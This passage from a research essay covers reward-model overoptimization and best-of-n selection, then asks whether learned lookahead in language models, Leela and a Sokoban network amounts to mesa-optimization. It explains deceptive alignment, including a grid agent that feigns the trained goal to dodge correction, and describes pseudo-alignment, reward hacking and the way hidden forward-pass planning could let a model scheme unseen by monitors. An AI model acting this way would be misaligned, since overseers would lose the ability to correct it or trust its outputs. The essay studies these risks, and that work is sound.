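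Reinforcement learning on the same scores also helped at first and then hurt, but with far more divergence for the same gain. Some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting the score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare methods. We therefore can't use it to tell whether training or search applies more pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of decline in models trained directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

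Random errors in the score explain only part of this. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

| n | Upper limit on pressure (nats) | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. But the winner's quality in the table still rises with n, so errors of this kind can't make strong selection worse than weak selection.

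Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Such answers are rare in ordinary samples, but strong selection picks them out.

In a simulation from Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, a filter accepts 40% of the candidates, and one in forty of those accepted is flawed. The learned score is usually lower for flawed candidates, but its errors on them are five times as large as on the others. With one candidate, the result is flawed 2.3% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 candidates raises that rate to 99.96%, while picking at random among the accepted candidates keeps it near one in forty, however many are drawn. The filter and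 the score can both be accurate on average and still fail under strong selection, because only the errors among the highest scores matter.

The decline also appears in practical tasks. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer each question many times and used a reward model to pick one of the answers. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

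How much pressure a score can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model of the problem:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(D, ln(1 + 2pM))).

M is the number of comparisons people have made, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of the true reward. If M is 300,000 and p is 0.001, the second term is 6.4 nats, which is about the pressure from picking the best of 1,600 answers. Selecting harder than that can't raise the limit, and doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats. In experiments with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, the best achievable reward grew roughly as √(ln M), although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The limit explains why the gains run out but doesn't by itself explain why they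 reverse. For them to reverse, the score must also be wrong in the way Wachi and colleagues describe.

### Hard rules and learned scorers in constrained decoding

Selecting by a score does serious harm only when there are many options, the selection is strong, and the score doesn't match what people want among the options it ranks highest. With only two options, the worst possible result of using a flawed score is choosing the wrong one. With billions, some may score extremely well for a bad reason, but a weak search will rarely find them.

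Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that act in a complex world. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective causes a catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives useful results. Unlike the agent in their proof, a program choosing words for a couplet can't bring about extreme outcomes, but the same three ingredients are present.

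A constrained decoder always has many options, and a hard rule, such as "contains this word", can also make the selection strong. If the decoder samples correctly from the texts that obey the rule, its distribution diverges from the ordinary one by ln(1/P(C)), where P(C) is the chance that an ordinary text obeys the rule. For a word that appears in one text in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats, which is more than that of best-of-60,000 sampling in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

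This pressure is usually harmless because a program can check the rule without error, and all texts that obey the rule score the same. If 1% of the texts that contain the word are bad, correct sampling will produce 1% bad outputs, however much computation the program uses.

The rule can still leave out something the user wants. Suppose the required word is so unusual that, out of every 10,000 texts the model writes, one uses it sensibly and two use it in nonsense. Correct sampling will then produce nonsense two times out of three, even though every output satisfies the rule. More computation won't increase that share.

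The risk increases when the program looks for the most probable text that obeys the rule, because the model's probability is then a second score, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that it is biased towards short texts. If the rule is that a line must end in "rabbit", an exact search might well return a line containing only that word. Beam search in methods such as NeuroLogic A\*esque probably keeps too few candidates for this to happen often, and a required length would prevent it.

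A learned scorer can meet all three conditions, depending on how the program uses it. Suppose FUDGE's classifier gives a token a 0.9 chance of success when the true chance is 0.1. If the program samples the next token using that score, the token is nine times as likely as it should be, relative to tokens the classifier rates correctly. Such errors can add up over a line, but the program isn't searching for them. If it instead wrote 10,000 couplets and kept the one the classifier rated highest, it would favour whatever the classifier overrates most.

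One remedy is to limit the selection. Khalaf and colleagues choose n by collecting true ratings for a sample of outputs and finding where the true reward peaks. They also tested a softer rule that picks at random but favours high scores. When the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, a properly tuned version of this rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can get worse beyond a critical n, and that a method that limits how far selection can move from the original distribution avoids this.

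Yu and colleagues change the score instead. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal states on typical answers. This network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so subtracting its error from the score penalizes them. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the harder reasoning tasks, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score gave 22.1%.

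## Whether internal lookahead amounts to mesa-optimization

The developers of a constrained decoder choose its score and how strongly the program selects by it. If a network learned to search during training, nobody would have chosen either. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named this possibility mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and argued that it could lead a system to competently pursue a goal its developers never intended.

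### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so behaviour alone can't show whether it applies. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

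Training is itself an optimizer, because it searches for network weights that do well on the base objective, such as a low prediction loss or a high reward. If the resulting network also searches, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), and the criterion it uses to choose is its mesa-objective. In simplified notation, with θ for the weights,

training looks for the θ whose behaviour scores highest on O_base,

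the network looks for the behaviour that scores highest on O_mesa.

Training scores only the behaviour, so it can't distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training data.

A system also has a behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets suggest the goal of ending on a rhyme, but they don't show whether the network represents such a goal and searches for ways to meet it.

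### Why training might produce a search

The main argument is that search helps when situations vary a lot. Suppose that training can apply P bits of optimization in total, and that the network will face N different situations, each of which needs its own solution. Training can spend f(x) bits on building an internal search, which then contributes x bits in whatever situation the network faces. It has to divide the remaining bits among all N situations. Each situation therefore gets

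(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The following figures use P = 1,000 and an invented cost, f(x) = 10x².

| Situations (N) | Bits per situation without search | Best x | Bits per situation with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The search adds almost nothing with ten situations but doubles the total with 200, at which point training should put everything into it. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model. Its assumption that situations share nothing fits poetry poorly, because a rhyme learned from one couplet is useful in many others.

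They also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. For example, a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Another of their arguments applies particularly to language models. People often choose their words to achieve a goal, so a network that predicts human text may need to model this process, and it could then reuse the same machinery to make its own choices.

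Other considerations favour prepared rules over search. Developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, so doing the work in advance can save computation. A limit on running time also favours prepared rules. Finally, training by small steps finds a search procedure only if partial versions of it already improve performance, and on the path-star graphs they did not.

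A language model's fixed number of layers strictly limits the running time of each forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues expect a network that can store intermediate results to be more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, and a model that reasons in writing can store them in its text. The same model may therefore be more likely to search in its written reasoning than within a single forward pass.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's network offers a partial test. It plays strongly in a single forward pass and looks ahead along some lines of play, but researchers have not found a tree search inside it. Good play therefore seems to require less search than that argument implied.

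### How a capable model can pursue the wrong goal

Suppose an agent is trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so training could produce either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to reach red things will go to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective matches the base objective on the training data but not everywhere.

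The pseudo-aligned agent still navigates mazes well but uses that skill to reach the wrong target, whereas a network that had failed to learn about mazes would wander or get stuck. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned about cases like this, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not, so a better search makes the result worse.

They describe several ways this could happen to a cleaning robot. It might want to collect dust, which works well until it discovers that vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant is quicker. Or it might want to reduce the amount of stuff in existence and clean only because it mistakenly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt, in which case it would behave worse once it understood the world better.

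Proxies such as dust also save work. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without calculating how an injury might affect the chance of having children twenty years later. Training may likewise favour a model that pursues a convenient proxy, because the model can use its limited computation for planning instead of working out what the base objective requires.

The most serious case is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only to protect a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that runs through a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on either of the first two runs, training corrects it and it always goes to A from then on. After the second run, there is no more training. The agent therefore reaches B only once if it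 goes there on the first run, but three times if it goes to A twice first.

Deceptive alignment requires an objective that covers what happens after training updates, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of correction will end. None of the lookahead experiments on poetry, chess or Sokoban provides evidence of all three.

### Selection, control and harm without search

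Hubinger and colleagues define optimization as search, which leaves out systems that steer towards a target without comparing options. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to their work, Abram Demski argues that "optimization" covers two different things. A selection process, such as best-of-n sampling, tries out options, receives feedback on each and outputs one at the end. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and each adjustment affects what it can do next.

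A system can combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller in the actual game, where it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. A language model under ordinary sampling also controls a single path, since each token it writes limits what can follow. Whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on whether it also selects among possible continuations internally.

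Demski points out that a controller can be powerful without any selection inside it. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without any visible representation of a goal. A guided missile may model its target's position and calculate a course from a formula, without comparing possible courses. Demski later used the names "mesa-searcher" for a trained model that searches and "mesa-controller" for one that steers without searching. *ASoT consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* makes nearly the same distinction, using "consequentialist" for all models that accomplish goals in the world, whether or not they search.

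The distinction leads to a good objection to treating search as the danger. The agent in the maze could go to the red furniture by following a learned rule, such as "turn towards anything red", and it would ignore the door just as reliably. Even people may not meet the strict definition, since it is doubtful that any part of the brain explicitly stores an objective that the rest maximizes. Yet Hubinger and colleagues' main example of mesa-optimizers is people, whom evolution produced and who now pursue goals other than reproduction.

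They partly concede the point in a footnote. They ultimately worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

Search still affects what kind of failure to expect. Demski suggests that a controller could be severely misaligned but would not explicitly plan to turn against its developers. A searcher could work out a new strategy the first time it became useful, while a controller would depend on responses it had learned in training. But those responses can be sophisticated. Leela's network learned to play sacrifices that an explicit search had discovered, and amortization could preserve harmful strategies in the same way.

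### Fitting a model to the context

Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" for a kind of learning that happens within one input. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), the term means that a network fits a small model to the sequence it is reading and uses that model to predict what comes next. This could help explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

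In the simplest version, the small model predicts each value by multiplying the previous one by a number Φ. Its error on the sequence so far is

L(Φ) = ½ × Σ (next value − Φ × current value)².

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, the error is smallest at Φ = 2, which predicts 16 as the next value. Gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks, approaches Φ = 2 in steps. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.02, the first step gives 0.84 and the second 1.33.

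Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent if each position holds both the current value and the previous one. They then trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that the first layer learned to bring these values together. A probe on its output could recover the previous value almost perfectly. They conclude that later layers use these pairs to fit a model by a process equivalent to gradient descent. They call this mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues, to emphasize that the network learned the process through training.

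The original definition partly supports this usage, since it counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search for good parameters. But the attention layer in the proof applies the correction to Φ without computing the error L, so it is debatable whether the network explicitly represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a regression in this way isn't agentic behaviour, since the network isn't choosing actions to achieve a goal.

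The inner objective is also unlikely to conflict with the base objective in the way Hubinger and colleagues fear, because both measure squared errors in predicting the next value and the fitted Φ applies only to the current sequence. In large language models, it is also unclear whether examples in a prompt cause any new learning. The examples may only indicate which of many already familiar tasks the model should perform.

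In-context fitting is therefore a separate question from lookahead. A network could fit a model to the earlier text or represent a later word to plan a rhyme, and neither requires the other.

### Four conditions for mesa-optimization

Four conditions help to compare learned lookahead with the kind of mesa-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues worry about:

- **Search:** the network compares several options.
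- **Represented objective:** something inside the network serves as the criterion for choosing among them.
- **Persistence:** the same criterion applies across different prompts, games or levels.
- **Divergence:** in some situations, the criterion favours something other than the base objective does.

A network needs only the first two to be a mesa-optimizer. Persistence and divergence determine whether its objective could cause trouble.

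| Condition | Rhyme planning in language models | Leela's network | Sokoban network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | two candidates in Haiku, no comparison shown | two lines of play in selected positions, perhaps compared only at the output | pieces of path compete |
| Represented objective | a target word, but no criterion for choosing it | an estimate of who will win, not shown to guide the lookahead | strength of a path, with some features of a score |
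| Persistence | not shown | stable preferences, such as for safe moves | same process in every level |
| Divergence | not shown | yes, but apparently not because of the lookahead | yes, in how it treats path length |

#### Rhyme planning

Haiku chooses the words of the line to lead up to "rabbit", so in a loose sense it pursues a goal. But the mesa-objective would be whatever made Haiku choose "rabbit" over "habit", and no experiment has found that.

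The prompt also sets the target. In a rhyming couplet, a first line with a different ending requires a different rhyme word, and the plan has no further use once the model has written that word. Hanna and Ameisen found that in Qwen-3, the features for a planned word appear to represent the word in general, whether or not the model is planning to write it, so the features themselves don't mark the word as a goal.

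Haiku keeps its ability to rhyme from one prompt to the next. This could reflect a lasting objective to rhyme well when asked, but many separate associations between sounds and words would have the same effect. Either way, there is no sign that it conflicts with training, which presumably rewards a rhyme when someone asks for a couplet. Haiku did end lines with "green" where the word did not rhyme, but only after researchers had inserted that word into the model's internal state.

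#### Leela

Leela's network has a better candidate for an objective because one of its outputs estimates who will win. The network learned to make this estimate in every position, so the estimate isn't tied to one game. But it would be a mesa-objective only if the network used it to compare future positions when choosing a move.

The puzzles that the network solves internally but then answers incorrectly are evidence against this, because its own estimates nearly always rate the correct move higher than the one it plays.

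The failures do diverge from the base objective, since the search that supplies the training targets strongly favours the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 77.5% of these puzzles, the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer matched that target better than the final output did. But Hubinger and colleagues were worried about a capable search that pursues the wrong goal. In Leela, the lookahead finds the right move, but learned preferences that are not known to come from search override it.

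#### Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They compare the strength of its planned paths to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how good an action is in a given situation.

Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "search" and "objective", since it mostly compares partial paths. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously describe what they found as "sort of a value function". Some of the network's choices result from uneven weights between directions rather than any judgment of value. In one level with two equally good routes, this unevenness makes the network push the box down first instead of right.

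Even so, this is the closest match of the three. The same process works across levels and can generalize well beyond training. With its path-extending weights strengthened, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 ones. It is reasonable to call the network a mesa-optimizer if a rough measure of progress that guides how it builds a plan counts as a score. Under the stricter reading, it is a borderline case.

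The network's objective differs from the reward because path strength does not depend on length. But in the level where the network chose the longer of two paths, the six extra squares would lower the reward by only about 0.6 points, while finishing the level earns 10. Taufeeque and colleagues reasonably call the difference benign.

### How much concern is justified

The Sokoban network provides the best reason for concern. It learned a planning process and something like a score through ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone programming either. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, on a far wider range of tasks, and Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be useful when tasks are varied. The Sokoban network shows that training can produce a simple mesa-optimizer, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is inside a single forward pass of a language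 model, which can't reuse its layers as the Sokoban network does.

Planning also improves as language models grow. Hanna and Ameisen found that when the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters failed to choose "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, so larger models seem to form plans more reliably. Forward planning, in which the model selects a later word, improved faster with size than backward planning, in which the model prepares the words leading up to that word.

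On current evidence, a sceptic can reasonably answer that a more dependable plan to write "accountant" still ends once the model has written the word. These experiments measure how well a model reaches a target and don't show that it has acquired lasting aims. However, the improvement weakens the argument that mesa-optimization is unlikely because training can't build a search gradually. Even partly developed planning helps a model choose the right word, so training can keep improving it.

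Another reason to study unwritten planning, according to Hanna and Ameisen, is that it could let a model scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims, without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output. Someone who reads "His hunger was" can't see that the model has already prepared "rabbit". If a model could prepare harmful actions in the same way, reading its written reasoning would not be enough to catch them.

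The limits on depth and the short range of the planning found in open models make elaborate schemes of this kind less likely. But a model could in principle pursue a hidden aim without working out a whole scheme in one forward pass, because its weights could store the aim and a short lookahead at each token could serve it. This would require a persistent objective, which the rhyme experiments have not found. Testing for lasting preferences would therefore reveal more about hidden aims than measuring how far ahead a model plans.

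Leela's discarded solutions show that lookahead doesn't always control what a network does, so researchers can't predict behaviour just by finding a planning mechanism. They offer limited reassurance, because an overridden ability is still present in the network. Changing one layer of Leela's network recovered most of the solutions. Sandmann and colleagues point to related cases in language models, where a correct answer can be readable in the middle layers and then give way to false examples in the prompt, or to a tendency to agree with the user. They connect such cases to the concern that hidden abilities may surface when inputs are unusual or someone is trying to manipulate the model.

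The preference that wins may not be the safer one. In chess, the late layers happened to favour caution, but in another system a harmful habit could override a useful plan, causing harm that did not come from search. The override therefore gives little reassurance by itself, but it is a reason to study a network's preferences alongside its planning.

### Evidence for a represented objective

The most direct evidence of mesa-optimization would come from changing a network's internal objective and nothing else. If the network searches for options that score high on its objective, the same search should find options that score high on the new one. The search should still use the network's knowledge and succeed in situations where researchers have not specified what the network should do.

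Injecting "green" into Haiku is a small-scale version of this test. The model used its ordinary skill to write a line leading to the new word. But the researchers chose that word, so the test changed the target without changing whatever had selected the original one. To change an objective, they would have to alter what makes the model prefer one ending to another. They might find a direction in the internal state that makes the model choose cheerful endings over sad ones, and then reverse it. If the model began to choose suitable sad endings for many unrelated first lines, including words that nobody had injected, the insertion of a single plan would be a poor explanation.

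Even then, the change might only act like an added instruction, as with the reward for even numbers in Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers would also need to show that the change affects a comparison between candidates.

The Sokoban network is a more practical place to start. Eight of its channels mostly represent target positions, with some showing boxes or the agent. Researchers could edit these channels to make the network treat an ordinary square as a target, then check whether paths grow back from that square and the agent pushes a box there. Success would show that the planning process can be redirected, although the objective would still be to put boxes on targets. A harder test would change how the network values paths, for example by making it prefer longer ones in levels it has never seen.

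To test for divergence, researchers also need situations where the suspected objective and the base objective would lead to different actions, like the maze with blue doors and red furniture. If editing the internal representation of "red" redirected the agent across many such mazes, that would tie its behaviour to an internal goal. If the agent went to the furniture without any edit, that would show only that it had learned the wrong goal or rule.

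A negative result would be harder to interpret. A network's preferences may be spread through the same weights that produce its actions, as in a controller, so that it has no separate objective to edit. Such a network could still behave harmfully in a new situation, so developers would have to test its behaviour there even if they found no search inside it.
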